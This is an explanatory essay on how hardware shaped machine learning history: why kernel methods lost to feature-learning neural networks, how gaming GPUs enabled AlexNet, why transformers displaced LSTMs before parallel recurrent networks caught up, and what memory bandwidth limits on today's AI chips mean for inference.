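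### A similarity score fixed in advance

An SVM's kernel, the function that measures how alike two examples are, is "chosen a priori", in Cortes and Vapnik's words. Training sets how much each example counts, but the kernel stays fixed. A neural network adjusts its early layers during training, so it also learns which features of the input to use.

A second-degree polynomial in *n* inputs has *n*(*n* + 3)/2 coordinates by Cortes and Vapnik's formula, or 501,500 for 1,000 inputs. If the answer depends on only two of the inputs, just five of those coordinates matter, but a standard kernel includes all the others in every comparison. Two examples that match on both relevant inputs can look quite different because of the other 998. The usual remedy is more examples, which a faster computer does not supply. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) notes that theorists have proved that on some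 problems kernel methods need more data than networks that learn features.

A researcher can respond by choosing a better kernel, and neural networks are one source of them. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its behaviour approaches that of a kernel method whose kernel depends on the network's architecture. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first practical way to calculate this kernel exactly for convolutional networks, and found that it performed "not much worse" than ordinary finite networks.

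*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) then removed the hardware limit about as thoroughly as anyone has. It spread the work over many graphics chips and handled up to five million examples, with a similarity table of about 100 TB. Its CIFAR-10 results help to separate the two explanations. Calculating the whole table with a Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute on one graphics chip, so hardware no longer limits that method, but its error rate is still around 40%. A kernel derived from a ten-layer convolutional network cuts the error to about 10%, but needs around 300 chip-hours, at least 18,000 times as much computation.

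Expanding the set of photographs 20-fold with altered copies brought the convolutional kernel to 91.2% accuracy. The corresponding finite network reached 96.0%, less than half the kernel's error rate. On a much larger set of synthetic images in the same style, a kernel with 1.6 million examples scored 89.5% and a standard convolutional network 89.4%. Kernels of this type also beat the best published results on three of six tests of predicting how mutations affect a virus's proteins. A kernel can evidently compete when it has a good measure of similarity and enough data, but for photographs that measure came from an architecture developed by neural network researchers.

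### Kernels that learn features

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole, 2022) introduced the recursive feature machine, a kernel method that learns its own measure of similarity. It fits an ordinary kernel model *f*, then calculates the gradient ∇*f* at each training example, which records how much the prediction changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging the products ∇*f*∇*f*ᵀ over all the examples gives a matrix that shows which directions in the data affect the prediction. The method uses this matrix to stretch the data along those directions, fits the kernel model again and repeats, usually for no more than ten rounds. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the two that matter should soon dominate the measure of similarity.

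*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) helps explain why this works. The first fit mainly captures the simplest part of the pattern, but its gradients already identify the relevant directions under the paper's assumptions.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) also dealt with the size of the table. It splits a large dataset into groups of at most 60,000 examples and trains a separate feature-learning kernel on each, so training time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. On 100 datasets of tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets, where the task was to predict a number, it had the lowest overall error of 32 methods, including neural networks, a transformer and the decision-tree programs most people use for such data. It came third on 200 tabular classification datasets. It also did significantly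 better than a kernel method without feature learning.

Neural networks have never dominated tabular data as they dominate images and text, so kernels could most easily become competitive again there. Elsewhere, kernels that learn features still trail neural networks. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version of these kernels to close a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

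More computing power alone would not have saved the SVMs of the 2000s on photographs, because their similarity scores were poor even on much faster machines. Their inability to learn features explains that defeat better than hardware does. Hardware also doesn't explain why feature-learning kernels arrived so late. A recursive feature machine with a few thousand examples would have run on a computer of the 2000s, but nobody had thought of it. Lock-in may have contributed to the delay, since after 2012 researchers interested in learned features had every incentive to work on neural networks instead.

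Hardware rules out exact kernel methods for language. A table of pairwise similarities for a trillion words of text would need about 4 × 10²⁴ bytes, so any kernel method at that scale would have to use random features, split the data or find some other approximation.

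## How did graphics chips bring neural networks back?

The neural network that won the ImageNet photograph contest in 2012 followed a design from the 1980s. Yann LeCun built a convolutional network soon after joining Bell Labs in late 1988 and trained it by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. The main design features have stayed the same since then, according to Communications of the ACM. But by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on neural networks, and many had moved to support vector machines. Hooker calls the gap between the design and its success "the lost decades" and blames it largely on hardware.

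Hardware is only part of the reason backpropagation came late. Geoffrey Hinton, one of several people who invented it independently, recalls in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that he and two colleagues worked it out in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. Hinton went back to it in 1985 and found that it worked quite well. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, gives one reason so few people were looking for such a method. Multiplication was slow on early machines, so researchers used units that were either on or off, which need only addition. Backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly, and LeCun thinks these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps per second.

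### Why a graphics chip suits a neural network

To pass a batch of examples through a layer, a computer multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions. A conventional processor fetches an instruction, fetches the numbers, does the operation, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. All the numbers travel along a single channel between the processor and its memory, which engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. LeCun estimates that a typical research workstation of the 1990s did 10 million operations per second. At that speed, multiplying the two matrices takes more than three minutes, and training a network requires a great many matrix multiplications.

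The matrix product has a million entries, and each is a sum that doesn't depend on the others, so a thousand small processors can work on a thousand entries at once. The pixels in a video game can also be computed separately, which is why graphics chips (GPUs) contain so many simple arithmetic units. An ordinary processor uses much of its area for caches and control circuits, which help with programs that keep branching, but a GPU uses most of that area for arithmetic. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) used the GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores that could read its own memory several times faster than a conventional processor could read main memory.

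The main bottleneck was moving data onto the graphics card. Raina and colleagues reported that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent copying numbers to and from main memory. Training a neural network can avoid most of this copying because the weights can stay on the card throughout.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, considered several methods for the GPU and chose neural networks, partly because SVMs, decision trees and others needed too much access to memory. For a short time, graphics chips favoured neural networks over their main rival, SVMs, but by 2008 another team had published a fast way to train SVMs on GPUs.

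### Chips built for neural networks

Engineers had been building chips specially for neural networks since the 1980s. At Bell Labs, Larry Jackel's group began in 1986 with a 12-by-12 grid of resistors that performed multiplication by letting currents add up. They soon found that being unable to reprogram the grid was a serious limitation, and that the input and output circuits would cancel the benefit of such small resistors.

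A later chip called ANNA could run a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond. LeCun says this was about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time, with comparable accuracy on postcodes. ANNA was nearly used commercially to read envelopes and bank cheques, but the engineers eventually chose software on standard signal-processing chips. Within two years, general-purpose reprogrammable chips could run the same kind of network just as fast.

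A 500-fold speedup in the early 1990s should have helped neural networks more than it did if slow arithmetic was all that held them back. One reason is that ANNA stored each unit's output in only 3 bits, which is enough to run a finished network but probably too coarse to train one. Researchers trying out new designs spend most of their time on training. Hooker blames the failure of other neural chips on the cost of custom silicon and the lack of a consumer market to pay for it. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that dedicated machine learning hardware "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". They preferred GPUs because every PC now had one.

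General-purpose parallel computers were not fast enough either. One such computer, the Connection Machine, ran neural networks well in the 1980s, but one of the people behind it told Web of Stories that it was still "thousands of times too slow to really make it work".

Neural networks did succeed commercially in these years in applications that used small images. A convolutional filter looks at a small window, perhaps 100 pixels, so it needs far fewer weights than a unit connected to the whole image. According to Communications of the ACM, this is why such networks could work on weak computers. By the late 1990s, the Bell Labs system was reading 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States.

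### From three times faster to seventy

The first gains from gaming cards were modest. Steinkraus and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a GPU a little over three times faster than on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. A year later, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) used a GPU to make a convolutional network 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. They also rearranged the convolutions into ordinary matrix multiplications, which made the same network 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on a conventional processor. In 2006, therefore, a graphics card gave researchers only a little more speed than better code did.

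Programming the cards was also awkward. Chellapilla and colleagues had to write their network as pixel shaders, the small programs that colour the points on a screen. In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, which let people write general programs for its cards. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes the scepticism about CUDA at the time.

With CUDA and newer cards, the gains became much larger. Raina and colleagues compared a GTX 280 with a dual-core 3.16 GHz processor running the fastest matrix software they could find. On their smallest network the card was about 13 times faster, and on the largest, with 45 million weights, about 73 times. Training the largest network on ten million examples would have taken under five hours on the card and about two weeks on the processor. They could train a four-layer network with roughly 100 million weights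 in about a day, while the published networks of the same type that they listed had at most 3.8 million. Scherer and Behnke reported a hundredfold gain for convolutional networks in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009).

The graphics card sped up some designs more than others. When Raina and colleagues connected each group of units to only one patch of the image, the speed-up fell to about tenfold, because the work became many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones. Researchers who wanted the full benefit of a GPU had a reason to choose designs with large matrices.

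In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used ordinary backpropagation to train plain neural networks, with many large layers but no convolution, on a GTX 280 graphics card. Training ran about 40 times faster than on a conventional processor. The best network misread 0.35% of a standard set of handwritten digits, a record at the time. The team had also added many distorted copies of the training digits, but the learning procedure dated from the 1980s, so the experiment isolates the effect of hardware better than any other of the period.

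### Two cards and a million photographs

Results on handwritten digits did not persuade researchers who worked on photographs. Many believed a vision system had to be designed by hand, and a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. Convolutional networks were already setting records in tasks such as detecting pedestrians, but LeCun says the field largely ignored them.

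ImageNet made neural networks harder to ignore. It contained over 15 million photographs, labelled by people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Earlier collections typically had tens of thousands of images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described an eight-layer network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet. A version of it won the 2012 contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

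Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. Each card had only 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so half of the units went on each card and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. The cards' memory limit thus determined some of the winning network's connections. The two-card network's error rate on this measure was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

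A GTX 580 could do about a trillion operations per second when multiplying matrices. Even if the two cards averaged only a third of that, one of LeCun's 1990s workstations would have needed about a thousand years for the same training run. Ordinary processors of 2012 were much faster, but if the speed-ups that Raina and colleagues measured still applied, a desktop computer would have taken between four months and two years. Training on ordinary processors would have been practical for a company with thousands of them, but not for a university laboratory that needed to try dozens of versions.

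### Google's cats

Google's 2012 cat network ran on 16,000 cores. It had over a billion weights and learned from unlabeled images. Some of its units came to respond to faces as well as cats. The blog post *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, on Educating Silicon, credited the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem".

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment at far lower cost. The Google team had used 1,000 machines. Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three servers, each with four GPUs and two four-core processors. Hooker wrongly reports the total as two processor cores and four GPUs, when it was 24 cores and 12 GPUs, but her argument still holds because the repeat needed so few machines.

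They also changed the network to suit the chip. In the Google design, each unit took input from its own patch of the image, and their first GPU code for this ran at less than a third of the card's potential speed. They then grouped the units into blocks, with every unit in a block taking input from the same patch. This turned the work into larger matrix multiplications and nearly tripled the speed.

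Their best face-detecting unit was right 88.2% of the time on a test where guessing scored 64.7%. Their best cat detector reached only 73.0%. Coates and colleagues then trained a network with 11 billion weights, about six times as many, on 16 servers, and it did slightly worse on faces and clearly worse on cats. AlexNet changed the field with a thirtieth as many weights as the smaller of these networks. It had learned from labelled photographs, so more computing power was evidently not enough without suitable data and a suitable training task.

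### How much was hardware?

Newer techniques also contributed. AlexNet used rectified units, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. The output of older units levels off for large positive and negative inputs, which slows learning. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that networks with rectified units trained several times faster, and said they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that units don't come to rely on one another. Without dropout, the network substantially overfitted, doing much better on its training photographs than on new ones. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, which offset some of the time saved by rectified units.

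In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to separate these causes by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network. The original, with 9,760 weights and 7,291 training images, took three days to train on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. A much more powerful data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop, probably because the network was so small and processed one image at a time. The original images were lost, so Karpathy used a similar set of digits. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original.

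| Version of the 1989 network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% |
| With newer methods | 1.59% |
| With about seven times more data | 2.74% |
| With both | 1.25% |

Newer methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and more data alone removed about a third. Switching to rectified units made little difference by itself in such a small network. Much of the improvement came from dropout and from training on slightly shifted copies of the images.

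These improvements still depended partly on hardware, because they needed more computation. Karpathy estimated that the newer methods would have lengthened the original three-day run to almost 12 days. The run with more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images, which would have taken about three months at the Sun's speed. Finding the newer methods also took many experiments, and researchers can run far more experiments when each one takes minutes. Karpathy thought that any large further gain would have required a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

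In the 2012 lecture, Hinton's list of obstacles begins with computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. He adds that researchers usually set the initial weights too low, so the error signal faded on its way back through the layers. In a later version, from University of Waterloo lecture slides, the computers are millions of times too slow, the datasets are thousands of times too small, and the list also includes the wrong type of unit. The change from thousands to millions shows how rough these impressions are. For comparison, AlexNet had about 165 times as many labelled images as LeCun's 1989 network, and its two cards had about 200,000 times the peak speed of a 1990s workstation.

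Hinton also describes a 1995 bet between Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, the co-inventor of SVMs. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton thinks both were wrong, because the obstacle was practical.

### Hooker on the delay, Sutton on the outcome

Hooker is right that hardware caused much of the delay in neural networks' success. Unlike expert systems, neural networks recovered from neglect once suitable machines became cheap. Hardware's effect is hard to isolate, because ImageNet and better training methods arrived in the same few years. But a network of AlexNet's size would have been impractical to train in the 1990s however much data people had collected, and Cireşan's results on handwritten digits show how much a new graphics card could improve the performance of an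 old training procedure.

The chips do much less to explain why neural networks beat kernel methods, which also ran well on GPUs but did not learn their own features. That outcome fits Sutton's account better than Hooker's. Without gaming cards, neural networks would probably still have won, but later and probably first at companies such as Google that could afford thousands of processors.

Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs a "hardware fluke". People who bought computer games paid for their development, and the designers had not planned them for AI. Chips that engineers had designed for neural networks, such as ANNA, never caught on, though someone trying to predict the future of AI from hardware in 1995 would naturally have studied those.

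## Why did transformers displace recurrent networks?

In the mid-2010s the best translation programs were recurrent networks, mostly built from LSTMs. They ran on the same graphics chips as image-recognition networks but used them much less efficiently. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, also as a translation program. It kept the attention mechanism that many recurrent translators already used and removed the recurrence. Within a few years, nearly all large language models were transformers.

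### 4,096 steps in a row

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A recurrent network calculates its hidden state at position *t* from the previous state and the current token *x*ₜ, as *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), so processing 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 steps in a row.

One step of a recurrent network on one text is too little work to use a whole graphics chip. Training on many texts at once uses more of the chip, but each text takes up memory. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the matrix-multiplying circuits on Nvidia's chips work in blocks of 16, so a chip with room for only four texts wastes 75% of the recurrent arithmetic. The chip also has to write a large hidden state to its main memory and read it back between steps, because the processors that calculated the state's parts are not the ones that use them next.

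In a transformer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another's key sets how much the first token draws on the second, and the output is a weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the calculation is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*ₖ)*V*

where *d*ₖ is the length of a key and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. No position has to wait for another position in the same layer, so the chip can process all 4,096 tokens in a few large matrix multiplications. Only the layers have to run in order, and the first transformer had six for reading the source sentence and six for producing the translation. This works in training because the whole text is known in advance. When a transformer writes, it still produces one token at a time.

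The drawback is that *QK*ᵀ has an entry for every pair of tokens. A text of 4,096 tokens needs about 16.8 million scores, and doubling its length quadruples that number. For *n* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes roughly *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*². In their model, *d* is 512, so attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but eight times as much for 4,096 tokens. The transformer can still finish a long text sooner because the chip does so much of the arithmetic at once.

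The chips also influenced how attention works. An older version, additive attention, scored each pair of tokens with a small neural network. In theory it needed a similar amount of computation to plain dot products, and it did better when the keys were long. Vaswani and colleagues used dot products anyway, because highly optimised matrix multiplication code made them much faster in practice, and divided the results by √*d*ₖ to counter the loss of quality.

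### Twelve hours on eight chips

Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model in 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and a bigger model in 3.5 days. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports that a recurrent translator with attention took 7 to 10 days to train on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, using older hardware. The table shows English-to-German results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

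| Model | Type | BLEU | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google) | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, base | Attention only | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Attention only | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat Google's recurrent translator at English-to-German translation with about a seventh of the training compute. At English-to-French it lost, with a BLEU score of 38.1 to 39.9, but it used about a fortieth of the compute. The big transformer scored 41.8 on the same task.

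The cost column measures chip time. Both transformer figures equal the training time multiplied by eight chips, each running at 9.5 trillion operations a second, about the P100's rated speed. So we can't tell from the comparison whether the transformer needed less arithmetic or just kept the chips busier.

ConvS2S, a convolutional translator, also processes every position at once during training, yet it scored two points lower than the base transformer while using about three times the training compute. If parallel training had been the transformer's only advantage, ConvS2S should have done about as well. One difference is that attention connects any two words directly, while convolution connects distant words only through a series of layers.

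Training soon became even faster. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports a big transformer that reached 29.3 BLEU after 85 minutes of training on 16 machines.

### What recurrent networks forget

Recurrent networks also have trouble with distant details. The network has to compress everything it has read into a hidden state, which holds the same number of values however long the text is. Training makes this worse. For the network to learn that a word on page one matters on page three, the error signal has to travel back through every step in between. If the signal shrinks by 1% per step, less than a twenty-thousandth of it is left after 1,000 steps, and if it grows by 1% per step, it becomes about 21,000 times too large. The LSTM's gates, which control what the state keeps, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

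In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. Among models with equal numbers of weights, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Poor memory would produce this pattern, while slow training alone would not.

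Gundlach and colleagues found that their small LSTMs needed far more computation than transformers. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM reaches 352-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 72% of the improvement in training efficiency since 2012 that they could account for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis of 230 published models, estimated the advantage at about sevenfold and the share at about 20%.

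The two estimates differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues let the transformer's advantage grow with the computing budget. In their experiments, the LSTM's error fell more slowly than the transformer's as computation increased, so a modest gap at small budgets became a large one at big budgets. If that is right, cheap computation of almost any kind would eventually have favoured the transformer over the LSTM, as Sutton would expect. But the estimate of 352 depends heavily on exactly how fast the LSTM's error fell with added computation, which they measured on very small models. They found very little published work on how best to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better training settings could narrow the gap.

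Recurrent networks' slow training and poor memory are hard to separate because they have the same cause. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) explains that ordinary training on a text of *T* tokens takes a recurrent network on the order of *T* sequential steps, and that the error signal may also have to travel through *T* steps. For a transformer, neither number grows with the length of the text.

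The same paper describes a way to train a recurrent network without the long chain. A transformer first learns to compress the text so far into a memory that helps predict the rest. The recurrent network then only has to learn to turn each memory into the next, and it can learn all the steps in parallel. A short final stage still runs in sequence. Networks trained this way beat conventionally trained ones on all five artificial tasks, including retrieving an item from far back in a sequence. They still could not reliably recall many pairs of keys and values. So some of the forgetting came from the training method rather than from recurrence. The experiments were small and used artificial tasks, children's stories and simple images.

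### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Since about 2023, researchers have found several ways to train recurrent networks in parallel, so they can now test whether these networks catch up with transformers once the hardware limit is gone.

The simplest way to compute a recurrent network's steps in parallel is to make the update linear. Suppose *h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ, where *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ depend only on the current token. Substituting the previous step gives *h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*a*ₜ₋₁*h*ₜ₋₂ + (*a*ₜ*b*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ), which has the same form but covers two steps. The chip can merge all the steps in pairs at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 4,096 tokens take 12 rounds. An ordinary LSTM passes its state through a nonlinear function at every step, so its steps can't be merged this way. Mamba-2, a well-known recurrent design, has a linear update, as do the "minimal LSTMs"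 proposed in 2024.

The xLSTM, whose developers include the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, has one type of unit with a linear update and a much larger state, stored as a matrix. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared models built from these units with transformers in 672 training runs, with up to 7 billion weights. At equal FLOP, the xLSTM predicted text better across almost five orders of magnitude of computation. Its layers need less computation than attention, so the same number of FLOP could train a larger model. The poor scaling that Gundlach and colleagues measured therefore seems to be a problem with the old LSTM rather than recurrent networks in general. However, Beck and colleagues tested only text prediction, and some of them work for NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM.

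A team at Apple kept the curved function. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, start with a guess at all the hidden states at once, measure how badly each one violates the update rule, and calculate a correction for every position. The correction is itself a linear recurrence, so the chip can merge its steps in pairs. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a plain step-by-step version. With about 7 billion weights, their LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better.)

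To limit the computation needed for the corrections, Danieli and colleagues had to simplify the LSTM so that each number in the hidden state updates independently of the others, leaving later layers to combine them. Mishra and colleagues object that this gives up much of what a recurrent network can express, and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds of correction a new design will need. They trained their own recurrent networks step by step, although this was slower. Their larger models had 7 billion weights, of which about 1.1 billion were active for each token, and all were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

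| Sequence layer | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (transformer) | 14.94 | 61.8% |
| Plain recurrent | 17.65 | 60.6% |
| GRU | 14.80 | 64.4% |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 65.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 65.2% |

The GRU, a 2014 simplification of the LSTM, did slightly better than the transformer here. Among smaller models, with 410 million weights, it had done worse, with a perplexity of 25.8 against the transformer's 23.3. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but these results go against the idea that older recurrent designs always fall further behind as models grow. All the models used the same training settings, so a separately tuned transformer might have done better. The GRU also benefited from a decade of improvements to the rest of the network. The models were trained on equal amounts of data, but their training times may have differed.

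Work from autumn 2026 extends these results to more elaborate memories. In *ParaTTT*, Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network as the memory and update its weights with every token. They train it in parallel by guessing the whole series of updates and refining the guess, much as Danieli and colleagues do with hidden states. Their models were competitive with transformers of the same size at 340 million and 1.3 billion weights. At the smaller size, they trained 4.9 times faster than an earlier design of this kind.

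Recurrent networks have caught up with transformers on ordinary text prediction at these sizes. This is better evidence for a hardware lottery than anything in the history of kernel methods, which still trailed on photographs after researchers removed the limits on memory and speed. But the recurrent networks that caught up differ from the LSTMs of 2017, so hardware cannot have been the only thing holding LSTMs back.

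Recurrent networks also still trail at finding a particular fact in a long text. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the plain recurrent network and the GRU scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and a similar design, and such linear designs generally trail transformers. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and can look any of them up, which no fixed-size state can match on a long enough text. For this reason, developers increasingly combine recurrent and transformer layers. The chip has some influence here too, because doubling the length of the hidden state in a conventional recurrent network quadruples the number of weights in the update, and a large enough matrix no longer fits in the fast memory beside each processor.

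Transformers also gave something up to train in parallel, because their chain of dependent steps is only as long as their stack of layers, however long the text. Danieli and colleagues tested single-layer networks on whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The LSTM and GRU were always right, while the transformer was right 53% of the time, little better than guessing. A transformer can get a longer chain by writing out intermediate steps as text or by running its layers repeatedly. A recurrent network's chain grows as it reads, so it may need fewer layers. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a small recurrent language model with two levels of depth predicted text about as well as the best non-recurrent one, which had 16.

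### Software tuned to other designs

These recurrent networks caught up partly because their designers could write fast code for graphics chips. Capsule networks, by contrast, ran poorly on those chips. Their layers add several dimensions to a convolution, and engineers already found ordinary convolutions hard to schedule on a chip.

In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard tried tools that search automatically for fast code and found that an hour of searching could leave even an ordinary convolution running eight times slower than it should. One search did beat hand-tuned code after about 17 minutes, but a whole model contains many such routines. The routines also accept data only in a few fixed arrangements, so a program that combines them in a new way spends time rearranging data. A researcher with a new idea therefore sees a sudden drop in speed, whether or not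 the idea is good.

Barham and Isard complained that engineers were getting better at running five-year-old benchmarks. The benchmarks of the time gave recurrent networks little weight. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a standard set of tests for comparing how fast machines train models, included only one recurrent network, Google's GNMT, and noted that it was less accurate than the transformer. A chip maker tuning its products for these tests had little reason to make recurrent networks faster.

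Mishra and colleagues ran into similar trouble in 2026. Their chip programming language didn't let them directly control the fast memory beside each processor, so part of each training step spent much of its time waiting for data from main memory. They made the hidden state's dimensions multiples of 16 to match the chip's matrix circuits. xLSTM and ParaTTT also turn most of their recurrence into large matrix multiplications. Recurrent networks became competitive again largely by relying more on the operations that chips already ran well for transformers.

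## What do today's AI chips make cheap, and what do they make expensive?

AI chips multiply matrices quickly. They are much slower at fetching the numbers to multiply, and fetching takes most of the time when a language model writes an answer.

### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it loads from memory. The roofline model uses it to predict a program's speed. In the version that *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* uses, a calculation takes at least

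max(*F*/*π*, *M*/*β*)

seconds, where *F* is the number of operations, *M* is the number of bytes moved, *π* is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and *β* is its memory bandwidth. The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can load the next numbers while it works on the current ones. On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, the line slopes upwards until it reaches the chip's peak and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof.

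Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It reads 3.35 TB per second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. A program must therefore do about 600 operations for each byte it reads from HBM to keep the arithmetic units busy.

A language model writing for one user falls far short of that. Suppose it has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 GB. The chip has to read every weight to produce one token, which takes about 21 ms. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or about 140 billion operations in total. These take 0.07 ms, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

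The usual remedy is to serve many requests together in a batch. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for one token of every request. With about 300 requests in the batch, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights.

Newer chips are faster, but their arithmetic speed has grown more than their memory bandwidth. For the B300, one of Nvidia's leading chips in 2026, the research group Epoch AI gives a peak of 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second and a bandwidth of 8 TB per second. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 35 GB, so reading it takes about 4.4 ms and the arithmetic takes about 0.01 ms. The chip therefore needs about 420 requests at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

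Batches that large often don't fit in memory. To generate each new token, a transformer rereads its record of the earlier ones, called the key-value (KV) cache. Requests can share the weights, but each needs its own cache. In a model with the layout of Meta's Llama 3 70B, an 8-bit cache takes about 0.16 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for 8,000 tokens. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves room for only seven such requests after the weights are loaded. A B300 has room for about 190, but reading all their caches would take about 31 ms per token, seven times as long as reading the weights.

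### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Memory is much less of a problem when a model reads a prompt (prefill) than when it writes the answer token by token (decoding). During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so it reads the weights once for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic usually limits the speed.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared two models on an ordinary Intel processor. BERT-Base processes its tokens together, while GPT-2 writes them one at a time. They have nearly the same layout and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length tested.

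Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long it takes to run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. Processing the prompt (prefill) takes about 1 ms of the rack's arithmetic time per user. Writing the answer requires reading 500 GB of weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 ms for the whole batch, plus about 0.5 ms per user to read the caches.

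The rack can work on one batch's prompts while it waits for memory on another batch's answers, but total output still stops rising at about 870 users. At that point, writing a token ties up the rack for roughly 12 times as long as reading one. Real systems are slower. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes time the chips spent exchanging data, so it probably overstates the slowdown from memory itself.

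Decoding leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and operators can use some of it for speculative decoding. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, but each correct one saves a full read of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size.

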